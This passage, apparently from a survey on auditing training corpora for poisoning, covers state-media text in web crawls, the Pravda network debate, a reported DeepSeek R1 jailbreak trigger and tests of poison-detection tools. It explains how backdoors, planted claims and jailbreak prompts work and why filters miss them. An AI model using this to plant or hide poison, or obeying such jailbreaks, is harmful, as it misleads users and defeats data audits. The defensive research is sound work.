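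Removing bad articles seems to do little harm to models. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, found that models trained on filtered Wikipedia text mostly did as well as or better than models trained on all of it, with the largest gains for the lowest-quality editions. A small team can therefore be fairly strict about removing bot-made and template articles, even when it has little text.

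### What the same reading would catch or miss

None of these audits tested whether readers notice poison. The table shows how a careful speaker of the language would probably label several kinds of poison under Kreutzer and colleagues' protocol.

| Poison | Probable label | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens after a trigger | Not language | Counted as ordinary noise |
| False translation in a sentence pair | Wrong translation | Counted as a matching error |
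| Text filed under a related language | Wrong language | Counted as a labelling error |
| Propaganda | Natural sentence | Passes |
| Planted claim | Natural sentence | Passes |
| Backdoor with an ordinary phrase as its trigger | Natural sentence | Passes |

The reader would give the first three kinds a bad label but would have no reason to suspect an attack. In mC4, 11% of lines on average were not language anyway. Dividing a dataset into lines also makes the gibberish attack harder to recognise, because the sample may include the random tokens without the sensible opening or the trigger. If the team removes all such lines, it may delete the poison without learning it was there.

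The translation attack described earlier used 1,024 false pairs among 430,000 in Malay and Javanese. A sample of 100 pairs would have about a 21% chance of including at least one. In WikiMatrix, 68% of the pairs in an average audited language were wrong translations, so a reader would not notice one more.

Propaganda and planted claims are a worse problem because they would get the protocol's best label, which depends on whether a sentence is good language and not on whether it is true. WikiMatrix includes a sentence pair in which the English half names Boris Johnson as the British prime minister and the Dutch half names Mark Rutte as the Dutch one. A reader can reject it as a translation because the halves disagree. A monolingual corpus has no second half to compare, so a false sentence about a prime minister would count as correct.

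Kreutzer and colleagues recommended adding a label for text that is in the right language but unnatural, and the HPLT readers used one. They also regretted not having estimated how much text was machine-made. For an audit that is meant to find poison, a few more additions would help:

- Sudden break: the text changes from sense to nonsense, or to another subject or language, partway through. The reader should copy out whatever comes just before the change, since it may be a trigger.
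- Claim to check: the text makes a specific statement about a person, product, medicine or border that the reader can't confirm. This should be separate from "correct", so that uncertainty doesn't count as approval.
- One-sided: the text praises or attacks someone and leaves out facts that a local reader would expect.
- Doesn't fit its source: the page has the wrong date, subject or style for the site it supposedly comes from.

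Readers can apply these labels only if they see whole documents along with the web address and date. A single line taken from a page may miss a comment planted under a good article. Addresses also help readers see when several documents come from the same obscure host. In a random sample of 100 Slovak documents, about five would belong to the machine-generated network. They would look unrelated unless a reader noticed from the addresses that all five were on the same two hosting services.

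Seeing the address can also bias readers, who may trust a familiar newspaper too readily. One solution is to have them label the text first, then show them the source and let them add a second label.

The extra labels will be less consistent than the original ones, since people disagree more about what is one-sided than about whether a text is in Slovak. An auditor can measure how much a reader misses by mixing, say, 20 purpose-written poisoned documents into the sample and counting how many the reader flags. A reader who flags ten has a recall of roughly 50% for that kind of poison, though with only 20 documents the true figure could be from about 30% to 70%. The test documents have to be prepared by someone who writes the language well, and in a very small language that person may also be the only one available to read the sample.

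## Propaganda and planted text found in real corpora

Readers who sample a corpus at random will seldom find text from any one source. But an auditor who already suspects a source can use software to search the whole corpus for wording that matches known examples or for pages from known web addresses, without having to read the text's language. Researchers have used both methods to measure how much state media is in public training data.

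### Searching for copied text

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the 189 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public corpus derived from Common Crawl, for text that the Chinese state had written or selected. They compared these documents with about 423,000 newspaper articles that an earlier study had traced to central government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

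Their software split each document into overlapping sequences of five words and compared the sequences on each web page with those in the known articles. It measured the overlap by cosine similarity, which is 0 when two documents share no sequences and 1 when they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. If no sequence occurs twice in either document, the formula is

similarity = s / √(m × n)

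where m and n are the numbers of sequences in the two documents and s is the number they share. Waight and colleagues counted a web page as a match if its similarity to any known article was at least 0.2.

Suppose a known article consists of one invented sentence: "The committee resolved to build modern villages and raise incomes for all farmers." Its 13 words form nine five-word sequences. A tractor company's page reads: "Our tractors help the nation build modern villages and raise incomes for all farmers this year." Its 16 words form 12 sequences. The texts share a run of nine words, which contains five sequences, so the similarity is 5/√(9 × 12), or about 0.48, and the page is a match. If the company had written "towns" instead of "villages", the texts would share only two sequences and the similarity would fall to 0.19, just below the threshold.

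One changed word matters less in documents of normal length, but the length of the page matters a good deal. When a page contains all of a known text plus other material, the formula reduces to √(m/n), where m is the number of sequences in the known text and n is the number on the page. The result reaches 0.2 only if the known text supplies at least 4% of the page's sequences. The comments that Graf and colleagues studied averaged 37 words, and this search would miss an exact copy of a comment of that length on any page longer than about 830 words. An auditor looking for short planted text would do better to search for long runs of identical words.

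Two research assistants helped set the threshold by judging whether pairs of documents showed signs of copying, from each other or from a third text. Among pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. So perhaps 5% to 14% of the matches closest to the threshold are false alarms.

The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Pages that mentioned football or the weather matched at about this rate. Pages that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions matched at rates from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. The rate was highest for pages about plenums, the full meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Someone who calculated only the corpus average would have missed how much of the text on these subjects has official wording.

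Waight and colleagues found 41 times as many matches as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison is a little unfair, because the matches can come from anywhere on the web, while the Wikipedia pages come from a single site. When they searched for text from Wikipedia articles in the same way, 0.13% of documents matched, which lowers the ratio to about 12 to 1.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included party newspapers, but also a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most of the matching pages shared only some passages with an article rather than reprinting it. Waight and colleagues think the matches come mainly from standard official phrases that have spread across the Chinese internet, and less often from reprinted scripts. A match therefore shows that official wording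 reached a page, but not that anyone put it there to influence a language model. Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been unintentional.

Text matching also works only when an attacker reuses wording. If a propagandist has a language model rewrite or translate every article, few five-word sequences will match, and the search will find little.

### Searching by web address

The other method looks at where each page came from rather than at its wording. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, used it to build WorldStateMedia, a collection of 118 million state media articles. They started with State Media Monitor, a database that classifies state and public media companies by degree of government control. They used a language model to suggest web addresses for each company's outlets and checked these by hand. They then extracted every page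 from the resulting 1,183 addresses in FineWeb, an English corpus, and in FineWeb2.

State media supplied a large share of the pages in several small languages. The last three columns divide the state media pages by type of outlet.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb2 | From state media | Controlled outlets | Independent outlets | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% | 0% | 41.5% |
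| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% | 0% | 37.2% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% | 1.6% | 38.5% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 85.1% | 14.9% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 222,000 | 6.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

State media here includes public broadcasters whose editors are independent of the government, such as the BBC. These broadcasters account for all the state media pages in Norwegian Nynorsk and Scottish Gaelic, and their pages may be among the best text available in those languages. A filter that removed all state media would significantly damage the training data for both languages.

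The Uyghur and Belarusian figures are also less clear than they seem, because about 40% of the state media pages in each language come from unlabeled outlets. Outlets known to be controlled supply about 10% of all Uyghur pages and 5% of all Belarusian pages.

The "controlled" label also doesn't identify the controlling government. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. Li, Haider and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, so the agency's older articles count as controlled too. An auditor of Uyghur text needs to know how many of the controlled pages came from Chinese government outlets and how many from US ones, since their accounts of Xinjiang are likely to differ greatly.

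The label applies to the outlet, and much of what a state outlet publishes isn't propaganda. For example, one of the sample articles in WorldStateMedia, from Azerbaijan's state news agency, begins by explaining that bees make honey from nectar.

State media's share of English pages in the web crawl fell from 0.36% in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025, but controlled outlets grew from 39% of those state media pages to 93%. Most of the recent rise happened because independent publishers began to block web crawlers, while controlled outlets mostly did not. So a corpus can become more slanted without anyone adding text to it.

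Searching by web address takes little compute and finds new or rewritten articles that text matching would miss, but it finds only what an outlet publishes on its own site. An address search put state media at 0.2% of Chinese pages in FineWeb2, far below the 1.64% that text matching found in CulturaX. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the corpora and the lists of sources were different, but one would expect a large gap if most official wording is on other sites.

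An auditor can combine the two methods, first using web addresses to extract a suspect outlet's articles, then using those articles as the known examples in a search of the remaining pages. This would help most in languages for which nobody has collected examples of propaganda. Li, Haider and colleagues dropped languages with fewer than 100,000 pages, so their results don't cover most of the languages in FineWeb2.

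### Whether state media changes a model's answers

Finding state media in a corpus does not show whether it affects a model. To test this, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese text. They trained separate copies on up to 64,000 documents of one kind: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects from the same years, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same English instructions.

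The researchers asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether its answers or those of a model that had only been fine-tuned were more favourable to the Chinese government. The model retrained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Training on the other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. So training on Chinese text of any kind accounts for part of the shift, and the scripted articles added to it.

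When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages said that it was. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles said that China was a democracy.

This experiment shows that scripted news can slant a model, but not how much of it would slant a commercial one. The articles made up all of the extra training and came at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have more influence. In a commercial model's training data, they would be scattered among trillions of words. The slant survived fine-tuning, whereas fine-tuning removed most of the effect of planted claims in Graf and colleagues' larger models. But planted text made up at most 0.1% of those models' pretraining data.

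The slant also carried over to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, and weaker in Korean. This fits the translation experiment described earlier, in which a backdoor spread only where the trigger's spelling allowed it.

Companies don't publish the training data of commercial models, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect signs that it included state media. They chose 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state media articles and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it supplied the rest, allowing for small differences. Five OpenAI and Anthropic models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion website,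 reports higher rates for newer models.

Waight and colleagues also tested three-sentence passages drawn at random from widely printed scripted articles, because a model could have learned a common official phrase from any of the thousands of pages that repeat it. The models could reproduce some of these passages too, which is better evidence that they had trained on the articles themselves.

The study also asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The researchers translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which language the question had been in. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other subjects. That test used GPT-3.5, a very old model, but *Model Audit*,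 also on the companion website, found a gap in the same direction in every commercial model it covered, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese and English answers about China was misleadingly small because its English answers were already very favourable. Comparing languages works well for finding a slant confined to one language, but it can easily miss a slant that affects both.

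Waight and colleagues then extended the test to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. If a country had little press freedom, models tended to describe its government more favourably in the country's language than in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

This is a correlation, and state media may not fully explain it. Censorship would have a similar effect, because it removes criticism that a model could have learned from. Text matching and searches by web address can't find articles that censors blocked before publication. An auditor who finds little propaganda in a language should still ask whether government critics can publish freely in it.

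### From a crawl to a model

An outsider's text can affect people only if a crawl collects it, a developer trains on it, and the training changes the model's answers. News reports often present evidence about one stage as proof of the next.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) mostly concerns the first two stages. DFRLab, part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, investigates online influence campaigns. It searched Common Crawl for text from several Russian and Chinese operations. It then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model whose knowledge ends in December 2023, would continue known articles word for word when given their opening sentence.

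| Source | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| English site of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites | 37 pages in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Mostly too recent to test |
| An article from RT, a Russian state outlet, about US laboratories in Ukraine | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages by the end of 2023 | No |
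| News pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | Addresses present, but no article text in the pages checked | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release on a Glassbridge site | Readable text | Almost word for word |

The RT result is strong evidence that the model was trained on that article, since the model could hardly have produced the text by chance. It doesn't prove that the article came through Common Crawl, because other sites may have copied it and Meta may have used other sources. DFRLab also didn't report whether the model would repeat the article's false claims when asked an ordinary question, which matters because a model can reproduce a text and still base its answers on better sources.

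The failure to reproduce Doppelgänger's text is harder to interpret. DFRLab takes it to show that pages in Common Crawl don't always end up in a model's training data. That is true, and filters remove most crawled pages, but this test is weak evidence for it because models memorise very little of their training data. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 6 billion parameters could recite about 1% of its training data. Llama may have been trained on many Doppelgänger pages and still be unable to recite any of them, particularly if each appeared only a few times.

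Glassbridge's news pages load their text with a script, which Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archived copies that DFRLab checked were empty. Script loading also kept most adverts out of the crawl in Graf and colleagues' study. The press releases were part of the page's code and were saved intact. An auditor who only counted Glassbridge's addresses would have greatly overestimated how much of its propaganda was in the crawl, so it is worth opening a few saved pages before reporting a count.

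### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network has become the main test case for whether propagandists can shape language models. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) summarises what investigators have found. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 websites in several languages. It published over 3.6 million articles that year. It appears to have aimed mainly to fill language models' training data rather than to win human readers, a tactic the American Sunlight Project, a research group, calls "LLM grooming". TildeOpen's developers also removed some Russian text by topic.

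People who study the network disagree about whether it works, and if so how. One possibility is that models learn its claims in training. Common Crawl's archive of the network grew from 37 pages to 40,000, so the text is available to any developer who uses Common Crawl. DFRLab notes that the network publishes a list of its pages, which helps crawlers, and concludes that so much propaganda will almost certainly skew future models on subjects that matter to Russia.

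That prediction goes well beyond the evidence. Even if all 40,000 pages were in a single crawl of two billion pages, they would make up one page in 50,000, and deduplication and quality filters would presumably remove many of them. DFRLab cites the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, but unlike a rare trigger, the network's claims about the war in Ukraine compete with a huge amount of ordinary reporting.

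The prediction is more plausible for subjects that only Russian outlets cover, and for languages with little other news. DFRLab's count includes only the English site. Repeating the count for the network's sites in smaller languages would be easy and more informative.

The network may instead influence chatbots through search. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a page can affect an answer soon after it goes online, without any training. Earlier investigations by DFRLab and the research group CheckFirst, by the American Sunlight Project, and by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that Russian propaganda was reaching chatbots this way.

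In an experiment with WorldStateMedia, Li, Haider and colleagues gave four models state media articles, then asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. The articles reduced agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 tests and increased it in 2. English articles, which governments aim at foreigners, caused the largest differences between answers in different languages. When models received articles from every country that claimed a territory, their answers were more consistent across languages but agreed with Wikipedia least often.

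This shows that retrieved text can sway models, but the set-up made that likely because the models had only state media to draw on. A real search would usually return other sources too. The models were also several generations old, and none of the articles were chosen to represent the Pravda network.

One can also reasonably argue that the network hardly matters. Chatbots may cite its pages mainly when users ask about claims that nobody else has written about, which few users do. They may also cite a page to say that its claim is false. If so, counting citations exaggerates the network's influence, and publishing accurate articles on neglected subjects would help more than hunting for propaganda.

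Testers could separate these explanations by asking the same questions with search off, with search on, and with search on but the network's addresses blocked. A false claim that appears only with search on and disappears when the addresses are blocked must have come through search. If the claim appears with search off, the model learned it in training, although perhaps from another outlet that made the same claim. Dates also help, because a model whose training data ended in 2023 can't have learned from an article published in 2024.

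For now, search is the better documented route. Nobody has shown that the network's articles changed a model through training, and DFRLab could not test this because most of the articles were newer than the model it used. The route matters because blocking a list of addresses stops the problem in search at once, whereas a developer has to remove the pages from a corpus before training starts.

### A reported backdoor in DeepSeek R1

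Both search methods require a known source, so neither would find a backdoor planted by someone nobody suspects. People are more likely to discover such a backdoor when they notice a released model behaving oddly. The DeepSeek R1 case began that way, and some later accounts describe it as proof that an outsider has already poisoned a major model.

The original report is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a post on the website of 0DIN, which rewards people for finding flaws in AI models. Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher, had a public GitHub collection of jailbreaks, prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules, for more than 25 models. In January 2025, users found that R1 would drop its restrictions if a prompt mentioned Pliny and asked the model to free itself in the same way. This worked offline, so R1 could not have looked the jailbreaks up.

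Figueroa and Pliny conclude that R1 "must have been trained on or partially informed by" the GitHub collection. They add that another AI practitioner, Dominick Romano, predicted in July 2024 that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models.

R1 had quite likely trained on text about Pliny, who was well known online. But the post offers no other evidence that the GitHub collection caused the behaviour. It includes no examination of R1's training data and treats the success of the prompt as confirmation. It also reports no control test, such as the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's. The prompt explicitly told the model to abandon its rules, and a weakly protected model might have obeyed it whatever name it contained. The timing is weak evidence, because much other text from mid-2024 would also have been available for training.

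Even if the collection did cause the behaviour, that would be poisoning only if someone had intended it. The post doesn't say that Pliny published the jailbreaks to change R1. People could use them directly against existing models, which is a sufficient motive for publishing them.

Others repeated the claim with more certainty. Banerjee and Aarne write that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1" by placing malicious text in public code repositories. They use the case as their evidence that such attacks are already happening, and cite only the 0DIN post for it.

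R1's parameters are public, so anyone with enough computing power can still run the missing tests. One is to run the prompt many times with Pliny's name, with an invented name and with no name, and compare how often the model drops its restrictions. Another is to give the model the opening lines of files from the collection, as DFRLab did with news articles, and check whether it reproduces the rest. The claim would be much stronger if the real name worked far better than an invented one and the model could reproduce the files. Calling it an attack would still require evidence of Pliny's intentions.

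## Tests of tools that look for poison in the data

Some tools score every document in a corpus and flag the unusual ones. Unlike searches by wording or web address, they could find poison from a source that nobody suspects. But each needs an example of ordinary text to compare against, usually from a language model or a clean collection of text in the same language, and many small languages have neither.

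### The filters that developers already run

Quality filters remove some poison by accident. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on material that opponents of AI are putting online. A service called Poison Fountain gives crawlers text and code that look normal but contain deliberate mistakes. Programs called crawler tarpits, such as Nepenthes, trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages.

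The researchers found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain code they checked. They then ran the service's code through the published filters for StarCoder2, an open model that writes programs. The filters removed 6.4% of it, compared with 5.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, so they detected poison little better than discarding files at random would.

Text filters did better against tarpit pages, keeping only 16.4% of them. After a trivial change in punctuation, they kept 91.9%, so they had been detecting the pages' format rather than their lack of meaning. Little of this material seems to have reached real corpora so far. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl and one tarpit page in FineWeb, but they could search only for addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit.

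Better filters need resources in each language. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish language models whose developers trained a quality classifier on documents that annotators had rated by hand. The developers then used KenLM, a program that builds simple language models from counts of word sequences, to give each document a perplexity score. A team can copy this method only if it has speakers to rate documents and enough good text to train a KenLM model.

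### Perplexity and outliers

Perplexity is the measure that Souly and colleagues used to recognise gibberish. If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If the four tokens of a short sentence have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is about 2.8. Adding a strange word with a probability of 1/10,000 raises the perplexity to about 14.5. In a similar text of 1,000 tokens, the same word would raise it by less than 1%, so a filter that scores whole documents would miss the word.

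A perplexity filter relies on poison reading less naturally than clean text. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this on three English fine-tuning datasets in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. Their triggers were ordinary subjects, such as AI, and an unusual way of labelling answer options. They measured perplexity with GPT-2, an old, small model. The last column shows how much poison the filter caught when it could wrongly flag at most 5% of clean examples.

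| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% |
| Mood of social media posts | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% |
| Open questions | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% |

The poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text in all three datasets, so the filter, which flagged unpredictable text, was more likely to flag clean text than poison. The researchers also tried flagging answers that were still hard for a model to predict after two rounds of training on the poisoned data. This failed too, presumably because the model had learned the attacker's uniform answers faster than the varied clean ones. In two of the datasets, almost every poisoned answer was easier for the model to predict than almost every clean one.

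Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering in the opposite direction might work, and on these datasets a filter for unusually easy answers would have been nearly perfect. An auditor who doesn't know whether the poisoned answers are unusually easy or unusually hard can check for both, but this produces about twice as many false alarms.

A tool called ONION deletes individual words that make a sentence much more surprising. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using four question-and-answer datasets and four kinds of trigger. The attack success rate stayed above 80% in 11 of the 16 tests, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 8 to 25 percentage points. ONION failed in every test where the trigger was a biblical style of writing. *ProtegoFed* (2026), a study of organisations that train a model together without sharing their data, notes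 that ONION can change many such sentences without removing the biblical style.

Some outlier detectors learn what normal text generally looks like, instead of using perplexity, and flag whatever is far from it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three of them on poison that looked like ordinary questions and answers on relevant subjects. Most settings found none of the poison. The best setting scored an F1 of 37.8 out of 100 and missed more than half of it.

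Scoring text with a small model takes little compute, but the results are unreliable if the model is weak in the language. A model trained on almost nothing but a Bible translation would score a news report or a joke as suspicious and a biblical trigger as normal. It would also give bad scores to dialect and informal spelling, so a filter might delete some of the most useful text. Training the model on the corpus under audit avoids this problem, but poison that appears often enough will then look normal.

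### Repeated text and unusual words

Duplicate searches compare documents or passages with one another, so they need no model or reference collection, but they assume that the attacker used the same text more than once. Counting repeated passages is better than searching only for near-identical documents. The deduplication step made no difference to Graf and colleagues' planted comments, and a comment is usually too small a part of a page to make two pages near-identical. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click on a malicious link, which a count of repeated endings would have found in any language.

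A word-frequency check compares the corpus with a clean reference collection. For each word, it computes

ratio = count in the suspect corpus / count in the reference

and it treats a reference count of zero as one. If the two collections are the same size, a common word might appear 50,000 times in one and 48,000 times in the other, a ratio of about 1. A trigger that appears 250 times in the suspect corpus and never in the reference has a ratio of 250. The check then flags the documents that contain words with high ratios.

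In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested such a check on fine-tuning data. It caught all the examples with an inserted nonsense word, "BadMagick", without flagging any clean ones. When they used a clean version of the data as the reference, it also caught every example in a dataset of facts that teaches a model to adopt Hitler's persona. It caught none in a dataset about Israeli dishes that also changes a model's behaviour, because no single word distinguished the poisoned examples.

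The check takes little computing power, but the reference text is a problem for small languages. If the only clean text is religious, the words for "election" and "telephone" will have very high ratios. Inflected languages make this worse because each word has many forms, most of them rare. Auditors can show a speaker the few hundred highest-scoring words instead of the documents that contain them, since a person can go through a word list in an hour.

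Auditors can also compare parts of the corpus with one another. If nearly all uses of an odd word come from one website or one month's crawl, the auditor knows where to look, even without a clean reference corpus. This method fails when a single site supplies most of the language's text.

### Patterns inside a model

A model turns each text into a long list of internal numbers, known as activations. In 2018, researchers proposed two ways of using these to find poison in the training data of classifiers. Activation clustering sorts the examples into groups with similar numbers and looks for a suspicious group. Spectral signatures, by Tran, Li and Madry, gives each example the score

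((h − m) · v)²

where h is the example's list of numbers, m is the average list and v is the direction in which the examples vary most. The defender discards the examples with the highest scores.

Suppose five examples have only two internal numbers each. Four clean ones are at (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −2), and a poisoned one is at (10, 0). The average is (2, 0), and the examples vary most in the first number. Each clean example scores 4 and the poisoned one scores 64. But if the poisoned example is at (1, 0) instead, the examples vary most in the second number. The clean ones score 1 or 4, and the poisoned one has the lowest score, 0.

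The method therefore works only when poison causes the largest difference in the data. In a web corpus, the largest difference is more likely to be between languages, or between prose and leftover navigation menus.

Zhao and colleagues compared three newer tools on fine-tuning data for a language model. CUBE clusters internal numbers. GraCeFul clusters gradients, the adjustments that training on each example would make to the model. GradSentry, their own tool, also uses gradients but scores each example separately. It breaks an example's gradient for the model's final layer into k separate directions of change, normally 16, and calculates the share of the change that belongs to each. With pⱼ as the share of direction j, the score is

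−(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

With four directions, shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give a score of 0.12, and four equal shares give 1. Zhao and colleagues reason that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model has already learned, so one direction dominates. A poisoned example must also create a link between a trigger and an answer, which spreads the change more evenly across the directions.

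The table covers the same 16 combinations of dataset and trigger as the test of ONION, with 10% of the examples poisoned. The last column is estimated from the published recall and F1 scores.

| Tool | Poison caught | Clean examples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 98–100% | 9–48% |
| GraCeFul | 89–100% | Almost none |
| GradSentry | 100% | Under 0.1% to 10% |

After filtering with any of the three, the attack success rate was at most 0.3%. These are strong results against triggers that ONION mostly failed to stop, but the test was easy in some ways. The poisoned answers all contained the same link, and a tenth of the data was poisoned. When 1% to 5% of the data was poisoned, GradSentry's average F1 fell to 82, which means roughly three in ten flagged examples were clean. The poisoned share is even lower, at 0.5%, in the corpus with 250 poisoned documents out of 50,000.

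Other studies report weaker results. In *ProtegoFed*, which has the same first author as the GradSentry paper, CUBE caught none of the poison in some tests. CUBE has to train a helper model on the data it is checking, and each organisation in that study could use only its own data. A small team faces much the same limit. Zhao and colleagues also found that neither clustering tool could run on their smallest sample. Li and colleagues report that defences built for one stage of fine-tuning seldom work against attacks from another.

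GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a model of 7 billion parameters. Processed one at a time, a million examples would take 6 to 14 hours, and a billion would take 8 to 19 months. Most web pages would take longer per example because they are longer than these questions and answers. The corpus of 50,000 documents would probably take a few hours at most, which is manageable even for a small team.

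Accuracy is the greater worry for such a team. All four datasets were in English, which Llama 2 handles well. A model that handles a language poorly has many things to learn at once even from an ordinary sentence, so clean examples may score as high as poisoned ones. Clustering has a similar weakness, because the model may group texts by script or spelling rather than meaning.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its source

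If testers have seen a model do something wrong, training-data attribution can help find the examples that taught it to. A simple version calculates the change to the model's parameters that would make the bad answer more likely, and the change that each training example causes. It scores each example by multiplying the two sets of numbers pair by pair and adding the results. If a change of (3, 0) would make the bad answer more likely, an example that causes a change of (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6, and one that causes (0, 5) scores 0. The auditor reads the highest-scoring examples first.

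A more thorough version trains many models on different parts of the data and checks which examples affect the results. Khaddaj and colleagues did this successfully with 100,000 small image models. That is little evidence of how many of 250 poisoned web pages an attribution tool that uses less compute would rank near the top for a language model.

An auditor can use attribution without knowing what poisoned text looks like, but someone has to supply an example of the bad behaviour. For a backdoor, this requires knowing the trigger or recovering it from the trained model. A high score doesn't prove poisoning. A page that refutes a false claim shares most of its words with a page that makes the claim, so both may score highly. A person who reads the language has to tell them apart.

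The method computes a gradient for every document, usually for more of the model than its final layer, so it should take at least as much compute as GradSentry. If the model is weak in the language, the top results may share little with the bad answer except the language.

### Checking medical claims against a database

None of the tools described so far checks whether a text is true. Alber and colleagues tried to check medical text this way in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. They added medical misinformation to a language model's training data until it made up 0.001% of the data. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the study, harmful answers to test prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

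The researchers then compared the models' answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of links between medical concepts, such as a drug and the diseases it treats. They flagged answers that asserted a link missing from the graph. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, reports that the check caught 91.9% of harmful content in near-real time. The review gives the same recall, along with a precision (the share of flagged answers that were harmful) of 81.3% and an F1 of 85.7. That precision and recall would give an F1 of 86.3. A precision of about 80.3% would match the reported F1, so the review may contain a misprint.

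The 91.9% detection rate applies to the model's answers, though people sometimes cite it as a rate for poisoned data. The check could stop a falsehood from reaching a patient without identifying the training document it came from. About one in five flags was wrong, and that share would be higher in normal use, where harmful answers are presumably rarer than in the test.

In principle, an auditor could run the same check on training documents. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of security in health systems, says that having experts screen whole training sets is impractical and far too expensive. That is true for a web-scale corpus but not always for a small one, which may contain only a few hundred medical pages.

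A knowledge graph suits small languages better than most tools, because a drug treats the same disease in every language. The software still has to recognise the drug, the disease and the claimed link in the text, which requires a medical vocabulary in that language or good translation. The approach also works only on subjects that have a database. Few databases cover village history or local politics, where a planted claim would compete with the fewest other texts.

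### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read every document in a corpus and explain why it flagged any of them. Draganov and colleagues measured how well this works on English fine-tuning data. In the basic version, the model looked for suspicious themes in 1,000 examples and then removed every example that matched one. In the informed version, the researchers first described the attack to the model.

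| Poisoned data | Version | Poison caught | Clean data wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted nonsense word | Basic | 100% | 6.0% |
| Facts that teach Hitler's persona | Informed | 100% | 0.07% |
| Israeli dishes | Informed | 100% | 0% |
| Two codes hidden in harmless answers | Informed | 100% | 0% |
| Hidden preference for a person, country or religion | Basic | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |

The 6.0% slightly understates the reviewer's performance, because the flagged examples without the nonsense word were bad in other ways. On the hidden preferences, the reviewer did worse than chance, flagging a smaller share of the poisoned data than of the clean data. The reviewer in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* rated the quality of each example and was also of little use against poison that looked like ordinary answers.

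These results suggest that a model reviews data well when the poison is crude or when someone can tell it what to look for. An auditor rarely has a description of the attack, but can still ask the model specific questions. Asking "Does this page make a claim about a medicine, and is it correct?" is likely to work better than asking "Is this page suspicious?"

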